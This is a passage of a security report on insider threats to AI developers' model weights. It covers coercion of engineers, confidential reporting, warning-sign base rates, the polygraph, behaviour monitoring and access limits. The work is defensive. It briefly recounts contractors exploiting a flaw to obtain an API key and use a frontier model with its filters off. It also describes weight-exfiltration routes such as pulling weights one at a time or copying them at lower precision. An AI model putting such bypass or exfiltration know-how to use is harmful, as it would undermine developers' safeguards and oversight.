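Coercion therefore played some part in about 5 percent of the cases, and was never the main motive for anyone who began after 1979. But most of the latest group volunteered, and volunteers have usually had no contact with anyone who could threaten them. About 27 of the 67 were recruited. If both coerced people were among those recruits, about 7 percent of recruits were coerced.

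Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer trap people and blackmail their relatives in the West, and fewer Americans feared that someone would reveal they were gay. Neither change helps an AI engineer whose parents live in China or Iran. Homosexuality is still a crime in dozens of countries, so exposure could endanger an engineer who has to return to one of them, or a partner who still lives there.

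The people in the study also differ from the staff of AI developers. Many of these spies held security clearances, which the government can refuse to someone who could easily be pressured through relatives. AI developers hire many people who have never been through that process. The study also covers only offenders, so it leaves out anyone who received a threat, reported it and never became a spy.

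It isn't clear whether coercion is overreported or underreported as a motive among those who did spy. A spy who still feared for her family might hide the threat even at her trial, but Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, and claiming coercion is a good way to do so.

The last column of the table is a useful check on the argument about relatives, because nearly half of the latest group had foreign relatives but coercion played a part in only two cases. The table doesn't show where the relatives lived or whether a hostile government could reach them, but even convicted spies with foreign relatives usually had some other motive. The 5 percent figure is a poor estimate for AI staff, but there is no better one. A developer should plan for coercion because the pressure is plausible and most of the measures are cheap, but it shouldn't assume that an engineer who phones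 her parents in Tehran is probably under threat.

### What governments do to people abroad

Transnational repression means a government acting beyond its borders to silence its critics. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, recorded 1,375 direct, physical incidents by 54 governments between 2014 and 2025. China was responsible for 319 of them (23 percent), Turkey for 160 and Russia for 100. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) counts 126 incidents in 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations.

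These totals leave out the method most relevant to an engineer in California, which is threats to relatives or other people who remain in the home country. The Congressional Research Service calls this "coercion by proxy." Freedom House doesn't count individual cases. New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’* quotes Gorokhovskaia on "a whole universe of digital or indirect transnational repression" and adds that such cases are harder to track and validate. Nobody knows the true number of threats, but it could be many times the number of physical incidents.

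These governments were mostly trying to silence dissidents, exiles and minorities, so the research, like RAND's examples of extortion, provides little evidence about threats meant to get at an employer. But a state that already has the officers and files for this kind of coercion, and is used to carrying it out, would need only a motive to use it against a company's staff.

More than half of the 2025 incidents (69 of 126) took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments cooperated with each other. An engineer who lives in a democracy is therefore less likely to be detained at home than on some trips abroad.

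### Why a coerced employee says nothing

The CERT models fit a coerced engineer badly because she may be loyal and have no wish to steal. Her colleagues might notice that she sleeps badly or no longer talks about her brother, but an illness in the family would cause the same changes. She may do nothing unusual on the company's systems until the theft.

She does know that something is wrong, however, so her own report is the company's best chance of learning about the threat in time.

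Suppose a caller tells an employee that her brother will be arrested unless she copies a file. If she expects her employer to dismiss her for reporting the call, she stands to lose her income and, if she is on a work visa, perhaps her right to stay in the country. She could then have to return to a place where the caller can reach her. A strict employer therefore adds to the pressure on her to copy the file, and the caller can point this out to her.

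Coming forward gets harder once a coerced employee has handed over files. Each file makes confessing more dangerous, while handing over one more seems to make little difference. She now has reason to fear prosecution, and the coercer may be the only person with whom she can discuss it. A promise of protection that covers only blameless employees would exclude the people over whom the coercer has the most power.

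### A confidential route and an honest promise

The company should name one or two people to take these reports who are outside both the employee's management chain and the team that monitors staff. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own employees. Such a team is useful, but a frightened engineer may not want to confess to it first. She also needs a way to reach the named contacts from a personal phone, since a coercer may have told her to show him her work messages.

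RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a program for reporting security risks, but a reporting address alone doesn't tell staff what will happen to them. A written promise could read like this:

> If someone pressures you to misuse your access, tell us. We will not dismiss you, demote you or cut your pay because someone threatened you. If you have already given something away, we will treat an early and complete account as a strong reason to keep you. We may change your access while we deal with the threat. We cannot promise that the authorities won't prosecute you, and we may have to inform them. We will pay for a lawyer who works only for you.

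The last three sentences matter because a company can easily promise too much. Only prosecutors can agree not to prosecute. In the United States, the company's lawyers represent the company, which can later give the government their notes of a conversation with an employee. The employee therefore needs her own lawyer before she describes anything that might be a crime.

She also shouldn't rely on a defense of duress. American courts generally require a threat of imminent death or serious injury and no reasonable chance to escape or get help. A threat to her brother's job doesn't meet that test. Even if the caller threatens violence, failing to use a reporting route she knew about could weaken her defense. The company should explain this plainly in training.

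A paid spy could falsely claim coercion when an investigation gets close. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the promise to people who come forward before they know of an investigation, and by excluding anyone who hides payments. Some liars will still benefit, but that seems acceptable because the company can remove a liar's access as soon as he reports, and it might otherwise not have learned about him for years.

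There is some evidence that AI staff report suspicious approaches to their employers. IANS describes a case this year in which a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt something was off and told Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the Times.

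American defense contractors and universities that handle classified work sent the government a much larger number of reports of suspicious contacts, more than 22,000 in fiscal 2025, down from about 32,000 in the previous report. Over the same period, the number of incidents the government identified as foreign attempts to get sensitive information rose from more than 2,700 to roughly 2,900. The volume of reports is therefore a poor measure of the threat, but it does show that people will report in large numbers where the rules require it, as they do for these organizations.

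Neither example involves coercion. The Google engineer had done nothing wrong and nobody had threatened his family, so he risked very little by reporting. It is unknown whether an engineer who has already copied a file would use the same route. A company can at least make this more likely by publishing anonymized accounts of how it treated people who came forward.

### Police, relatives and travel

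Before it receives a threat, the security team should know whom to call. Since February 2022, the FBI has had a web page explaining how to report transnational repression, and Australia, France and Britain have launched similar websites. Police can sometimes provide extensive protection. In October 2025, French police and the domestic intelligence service moved a Russian human rights activist between safe houses until they could arrest suspects in a possible assassination plot.

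Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan warn that police protection reaches very few targets. They also describe a Pakistani postgraduate at Cambridge who struggled to get help from the university or the police after receiving threats. An employer should do more than give a threatened employee a web address. It can pay for a hotel, a home alarm or a guard while the police decide what to do.

Contact with the authorities can also be risky for a foreign employee. In 2025, US immigration officers detained several exiled activists and deported a Russian dissident, whom Russia promptly arrested. An engineer whose visa is uncertain should see an immigration lawyer before an interview with federal agents, unless someone is in immediate danger.

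Relatives abroad are the hardest to protect, because no company can protect a family in a country whose government is making the threat. The company can pay for a local lawyer or help relatives apply for visas if they want to leave, but a sudden application may attract attention. Publicity protects some families but endangers others. The employee and her relatives should make these choices, with advice from a group that has handled similar cases. The company should budget for help before it knows what form that help will take.

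Travel is easier to control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that countries often inspect devices at airports under the guise of security, and that capable attackers can access devices left in hotel rooms. RAND cites reports that someone copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during a trip to China in 2007. It also cites a case in which US border officers pressured a NASA employee to let them search his work phone when he returned from Chile.

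The simplest precaution is to suspend a traveler's access to the weights before departure and issue her a laptop with almost nothing on it. She can then truthfully say that she has nothing to hand over. The company should do this for everyone with access, on every foreign trip, so that nobody can infer from it who has reported a threat.

An employee who has criticized her government should also ask a lawyer about Interpol, the international police organization, whose members can circulate requests to arrest people. In September 2025, Polish border guards detained a Turkmen activist on the same notice that had led Croatia to detain her three years earlier. Someone at risk may need to skip a conference, and the company should let her present remotely without harming her career.

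Some precautions against coercion can create problems of their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have given staff advice such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. This advice is harmless, though a little unrealistic. Some companies have also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, according to IANS. That would invite discrimination claims, and a married employee may have more to fear from exposure than a single one.

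When a staff member reports a threat, the company will usually need to reduce her access, both to protect the weights and to make her less useful to the coercer. It should keep her pay, title and interesting work, give colleagues an ordinary explanation for the change, and set a date to review it. Requiring a second person to approve any copy of the weights also helps, because she then can't comply alone. The coercer may ask her for the second person's name, so the company should warn that colleague too.

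### Pressure on the company

RAND's entries for organizational leverage and approved access concern the company rather than an engineer. An outside party's leverage over a company usually comes from one of four sources.

| Source of the hold | Possible demand | Board-level control |
|---|---|---|
| Investment terms | Technical briefings, a board observer, a partnership with another firm | Identify the people behind each investor; approve every side agreement; give investors no technical access |
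| Market access | Storing weights in the country, or an inspection before sales can begin | Decide in advance which countries may never hold weights; don't leave the decision to the sales team |
| Dependence on a supplier | Administrator access, or weaker controls in exchange for scarce chips | Keep a second supplier; require the security chief's written consent to exceptions |
| Government orders | A copy, a hidden connection, or silence about either | Name a lawyer and an independent director who must review each order |

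The best-documented case of control through ownership is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence bought it in 1970 through arrangements that hid the owners' names. RAND classifies the case as a supply-chain attack because it gave the two services access to the secrets of dozens of customer countries over many decades. The case is also a warning to boards, because most of the staff did not know who owned the company, and a threat model that began with the employees would have missed the problem.

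An AI developer is unlikely to be bought in secret in this way, but a fund that holds 2 percent can still hide whose money it invests. Several leading developers also buy computing from companies that own shares in them. These relationships are public and have ordinary commercial reasons, but they put the same company in two rows of the table, so directors appointed by a supplier shouldn't approve its access.

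Government pressure ranges from court requests to armed force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The board should consider this risk when it chooses where to store the weights and the keys that decrypt them, because no board policy would have helped those employees. Staff should also have written permission to obey anyone who points a gun at them.

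Lawful, secret orders create a different problem, because a company's security team may not know about the access they require. In 2016, former Yahoo employees told Reuters that executives had complied with a US government order by having engineers build a program to search customers' incoming email. They said the security team, which hadn't been told, found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading. If an AI company allowed hidden access to its weights without telling its security team, the team might shut the connection down. Or it might learn to ignore similar connections, which would help a real thief.

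Some orders forbid the recipient to tell even the directors. A board can prepare by making sure at least one independent director and one lawyer have the clearances needed to read such orders, and by instructing them to challenge any that seem unlawful.

Directors also have to consider pressure on the chief executive, who can approve exceptions that no engineer could. US officials believe that a woman with whom Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair is a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has said he didn't believe she was a spy, China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated, and IANS reports no attempt to pressure him. But an executive who was threatened could hardly report it to a subordinate, so the promise to staff should cover executives too. An independent director should take their reports and be able to suspend their authority over the weights.

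## Judging the warning signs of a recruited employee

A promise to protect staff who come forward helps only with people who want a way out. An employee who enjoys the money she gets from a recruiter posing as a consultant won't report herself, so security teams also look for warning signs. Governments have published lists of these signs for decades. The signs fit past spies fairly well, but they also fit many innocent people, especially at a company where staff work late, travel abroad and own valuable shares.

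### Signs on the official lists

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (2017), issued by the US Director of National Intelligence, sets out what people with access to classified information must report about themselves and their colleagues. The US Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011) lists 24 contacts, activities and behaviors that may point to a foreign intelligence service. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's training aid *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024) still cites CIAR as the basis for reporting. In Britain, NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) pays more attention to an employee's personal circumstances.

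| Group | Facts a company could record | Impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Access beyond need | Unauthorized copying, attempts to open restricted files | Volunteering for more than the job seems to require |
| Unexplained money | A gain of $10,000 or more, a debt over 120 days late | Purchases that look too expensive for the salary |
| Unreported foreign contact or travel | An undeclared trip, business or bank account | A short trip that makes little sense as a vacation |
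| Odd hours | Login and door records | Whether the late work was necessary |
| Personal crisis | Bankruptcy, arrest, separation | Disillusionment, emotional instability, a careless attitude to security |

A fact here is something that two people checking the same records would agree on. A login at 2 a.m. is a fact, but the Defense Department's warning sign is "unwarranted" work outside normal hours, and someone has to judge whether the work was warranted. A large deposit is also a fact, but it may be "unexplained" only because nobody asked about it.

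The Department of Defense can punish staff who fail to report any of the first 22 items on its list. The last two, suspicious foreign trips and unexplained affluence, are also reportable, but staff can't be punished solely for failing to report them. The directive gives no reason, but officials may have thought it unfair to punish someone for misjudging a colleague's travel or wealth.

The same list treats some explanations for wealth as suspicious even when they may be innocent, such as an inheritance, lucky gambling or a successful business venture. Aldrich Ames of the CIA did tell colleagues that his wife's family was rich. But many AI engineers really have become rich from shares in their employer. An engineer who sells shares several times a year could each time exceed the $10,000 threshold that the Security Executive Agent applies to people with top-secret access.

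Other entries are even harder to apply consistently. Under the American directive, staff are to report apparent mental health issues that might affect a colleague's ability to protect secrets, and any activity that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility for access. NHS National Services Scotland acknowledges in *Insider threat*, which concerns fraud, that some of the red flags it lists could be mistaken for the behavior of a conscientious worker. Technology companies use similar categories. The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, a security company, has separate headings for finances, alcohol, personal conduct and technical activity.

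NPSA is the most cautious. It thinks a single indicator is extremely unlikely ever to identify an insider reliably, and that even a cluster of indicators is likely to have an innocent explanation.

### Evidence from spies who were caught

Officials used many of these signs before they had much evidence for them. *Espionage*, a US government paper, quotes a report from about 1985, when nearly a dozen new spy cases were coming to light each year. The report called for a credible analysis showing that the grounds for refusing a clearance, such as heavy drinking, made someone more likely to compromise secrets.

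Two research efforts tried to supply better evidence. In Project Slammer, researchers studied convicted American spies directly. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) says the project aimed to use behavioral science to understand and deter espionage. The Defense Department's PERSEREC built a database from public sources. Its early analysis covered 117 Americans who spied between 1945 and 1990, and Herbig's study of 209 offenders extended that work.

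Interviews can reveal how a spy saw events, which court records often can't. The CIA's *Understanding Espionage* describes difficult life circumstances as "triggers" that spies saw as justifying what they did. The paper also acknowledges that prisoners may not tell the truth and, in that context, discusses interviews with their closest associates. But associates' memories can be unreliable too, because after an arrest people search them for anything odd, and a colleague's new car becomes more memorable than it was when they first saw it.

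Neither effort can show how common the same signs were among innocent colleagues. MITRE's behavioral scientists require that comparison before they call a pattern an indicator.

Studying only people who were caught creates a separate bias. Suppose that out of 100 spies, 20 spend conspicuously and 80 live modestly. If investigators catch half of the spenders but only 5 percent of the others, they will catch 14 spies, 10 of them spenders. A researcher who studied those 14 would conclude that 71 percent of spies spend conspicuously, when the true figure is 20 percent. Investigators who relied on that finding would keep looking at spending and keep missing most of the modest ones.

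In an article for CREST, a research center on security threats, the British personnel security specialist Paul Martin argues that the number of known cases measures an organization's ability to detect insiders, not the risk it faces. New Zealand's NZSIS guidance derives its observable behaviors from reviews of past cases, and calls these "the lessons of hindsight." Past cases are a reasonable place to start, but signs drawn from them may work best on the kind of spy who would have been caught without them.

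### Why colleagues rarely report

Many warning signs are visible only to an employee's coworkers. The Security Executive Agent therefore requires people with clearances to report colleagues' excessive debts, alcohol abuse and unwillingness to follow rules. ClearanceJobs (2021), a trade site, calls this duty the "nark rule," which suggests that it is unpopular.

PERSEREC studied the question in the early 2000s and found that supervisors and coworkers very rarely made these reports. They were generally willing to report behavior plainly related to spying, such as copying secret files, but much less willing to report drinking, debt or a divorce, because they saw no connection to security and didn't want to damage someone's career. In response, PERSEREC drew up a shorter list of behaviors directly linked to espionage.

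Nobody can say exactly how often people notice warning signs and don't report them, because nobody counts the unreported signs. The closest figures concern other crimes. In 2004, the US Secret Service and CERT examined 23 insider incidents in banking and finance. In 85 percent of them, someone besides the insider knew at least part of what was planned or under way, but those who knew were mostly accomplices or beneficiaries. Coworkers knew in about a fifth of the incidents.

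According to ClearanceJobs, some people delay reporting or never report because the instruction to tell "agency heads or designees" leaves them unsure whom to contact. Even when someone passes on a concern, it may not reach other departments. NPSA says that in some organizations that suffered insider acts, one department knew about the person's troubling behavior but had not told the others.

A colleague's impression can be too weak to act on by itself but become valuable once there is independent evidence of a spy. In 1996, a coworker of Ana Montes, a Cuban spy in the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that she might be under Cuban influence. A security official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. Four years later, he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and remembered the interview.

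Colleagues who keep quiet about a friend's debts also have a point. They judge that the friend almost certainly isn't a spy, and they are right, because very few people in debt are spies.

### Most of the people a test flags are innocent

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff and 3 of them have been recruited, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The security team has a test that flags 80 percent of recruited employees and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones. Both figures would be impressive for any warning sign on the official lists.

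| | Recruited | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 2,997 | 3,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 2.4 | 149.9 | 152.3 |
| Flagged again by a second, independent test | 1.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

The test flags about 152 people, of whom an average of 2.4, or 1.6 percent, are recruited, so a manager who treated a flag as proof would almost always be wrong.

The same calculation is easier to extend to a second test when written as odds. Before any test, the odds that a given employee is recruited are 1 to 999. A flag is 16 times as likely for a recruited employee as for an innocent one (80 ÷ 5), so it raises the odds to 16 to 999. If everyone flagged then takes an equally good, independent test, a second flag raises the odds to 256 to 999, or about 20 percent. But requiring two flags catches only 64 percent of recruited employees (0.8 × 0.8), so on average about one of the three escapes.

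The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 100, meaning 30 recruited employees instead of 3, about 14 percent of the people flagged by one test would be recruited. If it were 1 in 10,000, about 0.2 percent would be.

This gives a company good reason to limit the search to people who can reach the weights. Suppose 50 of the 3,000 employees can copy them, and recruiters have concentrated on that group, so that one of the three recruited employees is in it. The same test would flag about three of the 50, and each person flagged would have about a 25 percent chance of being a recruit. The improvement comes entirely from the higher base rate, so it disappears if recruiters have spread their efforts evenly across the company.

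### Why real signs are not independent

The jump from 1.6 to 20 percent holds only if an innocent person who fails one test is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the other. Real warning signs are rarely independent in this way, because one event can produce several of them. An engineer who has just been allowed to sell her shares may pay off her debts, buy a house, take a long trip abroad and lose interest in her next promotion. At least three of these signs are on the official lists, but they all have the same innocent cause.

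Suppose that the second test also flags 40 percent of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 5 percent. It would then flag about 60 innocent people and 1.9 recruited ones. The chance that someone flagged twice is recruited would be about 3 percent instead of 20 percent.

The tests can also miss the same people. A recruiter who teaches an engineer to hide her payments will probably also teach her to declare her trips and keep normal hours. Investigating anyone who fails at least one of the three tests should catch over 99 percent of recruited employees if the tests are independent. But if employees who pass one test have been coached to pass all three, the extra tests add very little except more false alarms.

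Signs are more useful in combination when they come from different sources and have different innocent causes. For example, an engineer's undeclared consulting contract and attempt to open a backup of the weights are less likely to share an innocent explanation than a new house and a foreign trip.

### What the polygraph shows about screening

The most thoroughly studied test for spies is the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and worked through an example with 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. The example assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

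| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch 80 percent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient enough to reduce false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The lenient test classifies over 99.5 percent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

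Even these results are optimistic. The National Research Council reviewed laboratory data with a median accuracy index of 0.86, but nearly all the research concerned a specific incident, such as a mock theft. Screening questions are vaguer than a question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?", which has a clear answer, and an employee may not know whether her truthful answer counts as a lie.

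The National Research Council found that the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty or pose a threat, matters far more than a polygraph test's accuracy or threshold. If a criminal suspect already has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, failing a fairly good polygraph test raises that chance to 81 percent. In a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a serious threat, someone who fails the same test has a 0.4 percent chance of being one. The council stressed that this reasoning applies to any test of similar accuracy, so it also covers lists of warning signs and monitoring software.

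The council also found some evidence that truthful people from stigmatized groups, and truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, can show the same responses as liars. An engineer who knows that her nationality makes her a suspect could therefore fail the test because of the suspicion, even if she is truthful. The council was also concerned that people with strong motives and good resources could learn to defeat the test. A state's recruit fits that description better than an ordinary thief does. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying.

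In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed research published since the council's report, including claims of 90 percent accuracy or better. They concluded that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the council's main conclusions still stood.

Governments still use polygraphs, though sometimes on fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records that the department's screening program shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that Pentagon investigators tested the staff members in September while looking for the source of leaks to journalists. If one of the 50 was the source, the base rate was 2 percent, which is much higher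 than in general screening but well below the 10 percent or more that the council considered typical of investigations into a specific event.

Adding AI to these assessments may not help. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* that as of July the Pentagon was preparing tools to estimate staff trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Critics said that reading minds from speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacked scientific support and would compound errors. The agency that vets clearance holders has since said that its current polygraph research doesn't use generative AI, large language models or facial expression coding.

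Most American AI developers can't use polygraphs to screen employees. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests, with limited exceptions such as the investigation of a specific theft. The law also covers devices used to judge honesty from stress in the voice, so a company should get legal advice before buying AI software sold for the same purpose.

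The council did think that polygraph screening could deter some people and lead others to confess. These benefits depend on staff believing in the test, whether or not it works. But managers who also believe in it may relax other protections, which the council considered a danger.

### Automated behavior monitoring

Software can check far more behavior than a manager can. A typical system records each employee's usual logins, file use and transfers, then gives a high score to activity that differs from the person's habits or those of colleagues in similar jobs. An analyst reviews the activity with the highest scores.

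Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported one of the more realistic public tests in 2013. Their system analyzed real company data, about 5.5 million actions a day by some 5,500 employees, into which a separate team had inserted invented malicious activity. The best accuracy index was 0.979, well above the polygraph's. Among the 50 days of individual activity that the system ranked most suspicious, malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in the data as a whole.

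A 65-fold improvement would save analysts a lot of time. But if only one day of individual activity in 10,000 were malicious, more than 99 percent of the flagged days would still be innocent. The malicious activity in the test was also invented, so the test doesn't show how well the system would detect someone who knew about the monitoring and had a professional advising them.

Companies rarely release logs of their employees' activity, so many researchers test their detection software on artificial data from CERT. CERT simulated the logins, emails, web visits, file use and portable drive use at an imaginary company, then added insiders who followed written scenarios. Machine learning papers, including recent ones on deep neural networks, regularly report accuracies above 95 percent on this data. There are several reasons to expect worse results in a real company.

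The artificial company may contain far too many insiders. In one popular version of the data, CERT deliberately put 70 among 1,000 employees to provide enough examples. A test that catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 103 people there, and 55 percent of them would be insiders. At the company with 3 recruited employees among 3,000, only 1.6 percent of the people flagged by the same test would be recruited.

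Accuracy can also mislead when insiders are rare. If 5 of 4,000 employees were insiders, a program that classified everyone as innocent would be 99.9 percent accurate but catch none of them.

The scenarios also make detection easier. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a portable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. In another, an employee browses job sites, approaches a competitor and copies data to a portable drive at a much higher rate than before. Both employees are plausible as self-motivated insiders, but neither resembles a recruited engineer who keeps her job and already reads the weights as part of her work. A program can score well by learning the scenarios that CERT's researchers wrote, without learning anything general about theft.

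Real employees are also less predictable than simulated ones. They change teams, rush to meet deadlines and go on parental leave. An engineer at an AI developer may leave AI agents running under her account overnight, so the logs show hours of activity while she sleeps. MITRE's experiments on live networks found that activity at odd hours was of little use as a warning sign unless the hours were extreme. Those experiments are a better guide here than the artificial data.

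Some studies also divide their data in a way that can make the test too easy. If a researcher randomly splits days of activity between training and testing, the software may be trained on one day of an insider's theft and tested on the next day of the same theft. A security team has no earlier examples of a new insider's theft to train on. A fairer test keeps all of each insider's activity in either the training data or the test data, and uses earlier months to predict later ones.

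CERT's data is still useful for comparing two programs under the same conditions. To estimate how many false alarms a product will produce, a company should run it on the company's own past logs and count the alerts, since those logs contain very few thefts. To estimate what the product would miss, the company can authorize a few trusted staff to try copying a dummy file the size of the weights.

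### The case for using signs anyway

People who work in counterintelligence use warning signs to decide where to look, not whom to punish, so a flag that is wrong 98 percent of the time can still be useful if it is quick to check. Reviewing the access logs of 152 flagged people for 15 minutes each would take 38 hours, or about a week of one analyst's time, and would give the analyst a closer look at two or three recruited employees among 3,000 staff.

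The National Research Council similarly wrote that if an agency must use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed follow-up investigation, not a decision about someone's job. It compared this with medicine, where doctors sometimes follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but warned that security screening has no equally accurate second test, so the follow-up has to be ordinary investigation.

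The reply works only if the first check really is cheap and discreet. Interviewing 152 people about their loyalty would cost far more than 38 hours, because nearly 150 of them would learn that their employer had suspected them of spying for no good reason. They would probably tell their friends, and some would stop reporting strange messages from recruiters. A log review of work systems under a published policy does much less harm. (What the company does after a sign survives that review is a separate question.)

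Supporters also argue, rightly, that some signs are much more informative than others. This answers the base-rate problem better than the argument that checking takes little effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of recruited employees hide a paid outside contact that the rules require them to declare, and that one innocent employee in 200 does the same. Among 3,000 staff, three of them recruited, about 1.5 recruited and 15 innocent people would show this sign, so roughly 9 percent of those who show it would be recruited. A sign can therefore be useful without appearing in most recruited employees, as long as very few innocent ones show it.

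Hidden contacts and unneeded access are also more closely connected to the theft than spending or mood. A recruiter has to communicate with the engineer somehow, and an engineer who can't yet read the weights has to gain access. Stealing a file doesn't require a change in spending or mood. But the absence of hidden contacts or unneeded access proves little, because a recruiter can choose someone who already has access, and a recruiter posing as a consultant may tell the engineer to declare the contract.

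Personal crises deserve different treatment because they are common, they may make an employee easier to recruit or threaten, and the company can often help. NPSA's newer training points out that not everyone who shows the usual combination of problems, stress and troubling behavior becomes a threat. Martin similarly recommends a welfare approach, in which the organization helps with the problem rather than punishing the employee. An employee who thinks that admitting to debt will put her under investigation will hide it, so the company can't help her before a stranger offers to pay it off.

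### Ranking signs for AI staff

No company can measure what share of its recruited employees show a given sign, but it can measure how common the sign is among all staff. Because nearly all staff are innocent, that figure is a good estimate of how common the sign is among innocent staff. It also limits how much the sign can reveal. The table assumes that 1 in 1,000 employees has been recruited and, generously, that every recruited employee shows the sign.

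| Share of innocent staff who show the sign | Highest possible chance that someone with the sign is recruited |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

If half of the engineers work late, working late is not a useful sign that an engineer is a spy, even if there are good reasons to expect spies to work late.

1. *Count the sign among people in the same role over an ordinary year.* Use totals without names where possible. Compare researchers with researchers, because a salesperson's travel would look strange for a data-center technician.
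2. *Drop any sign that more than about one person in 20 shows.* The exact cutoff matters less than having one.
3. *Give a reason why a recruited employee would show each remaining sign more often.* Rarity alone isn't enough. Few engineers play the harp, but harpists aren't suspicious.
4. *Put signs that somebody can check from records above signs that depend on an opinion.*

The likely result at an AI developer looks something like this, although each company should replace the middle column with its own counts.

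| Sign | Among innocent AI staff | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Works late or at weekends | Very common | None |
| Sudden wealth or expensive purchases | Common, because of shares and high pay | None by itself |
| Foreign travel, friends or relatives | Common | Offer protection and advice |
| Debt, illness, divorce or unhappiness at work | Fairly common in any year | Offer help, outside the security team |
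| Requests for access that the role doesn't need | Uncommon if roles are well defined | Ask the manager for the reason |
| Undeclared paid work or foreign contact that a clear rule covers | Rare | Check the facts, starting with whether she knew the rule |
| Attempts to avoid logging or transfer limits on the weights | Very rare | Review at once |
| A bulk copy of the weights with no matching task | Very rare | Stop the transfer, then ask |

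Unnecessary access requests and breaches of the rule on outside work are useful warning signs only if the company makes them rare among innocent employees. An unnecessary request is not evidence of recruitment if engineers routinely ask for broad access to save time, and innocent people will often break a rule that nobody understands. Clear roles and short, specific rules therefore improve detection even before the company buys any software.

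The company should repeat the count at least once a year and after any large change. For example, a stock-market listing can make nearly all of the company's senior engineers suddenly wealthy within months.

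## Limiting what one insider can take and handling a suspicion

Even carefully ranked warning signs will miss some recruited employees. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40 percent of cases, someone had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, which suggests nobody had in most cases. A developer should therefore choose access controls that would still work if a trusted engineer already works for someone else.

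The hypothetical engineer could take the weights because she could read the files, copy them to another machine and send terabytes out of the company. Her employer could probably have withheld all three permissions and still let her do her job.

### Five ways to limit access

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work with them freely inside an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them under a limit on how much data they can take out. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the right number. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

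Two-person approval stops anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code. This protects against an engineer who is bribed, threatened or fooled by a fake message from her manager. SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours before a change to the weight-access code takes effect, so an attacker who controls two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

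An interface can also let people use the weights without reading them. For ordinary use, it accepts and returns text. For further training, researchers can send in numbers and get back the results and the gradients, which show how to adjust the model. RAND warns that some harmless-looking functions expose the weights. For example, an engineer can repeatedly call a function that returns one weight at a time until she has them all.

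A case at Anthropic suggests the benefit of an interface that returns only text. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 revealed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. The contractors may not have tried, but such an interface would have made it much harder.

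Outbound limits cap how much data can leave. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the files, because a thief could copy each weight at lower precision or take only part of the model. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes or less.

| Researchers working together | Time to remove 100 GB at 1 GB a month each |
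|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years 4 months |
| 2 | 4 years 2 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 50 | 2 months |

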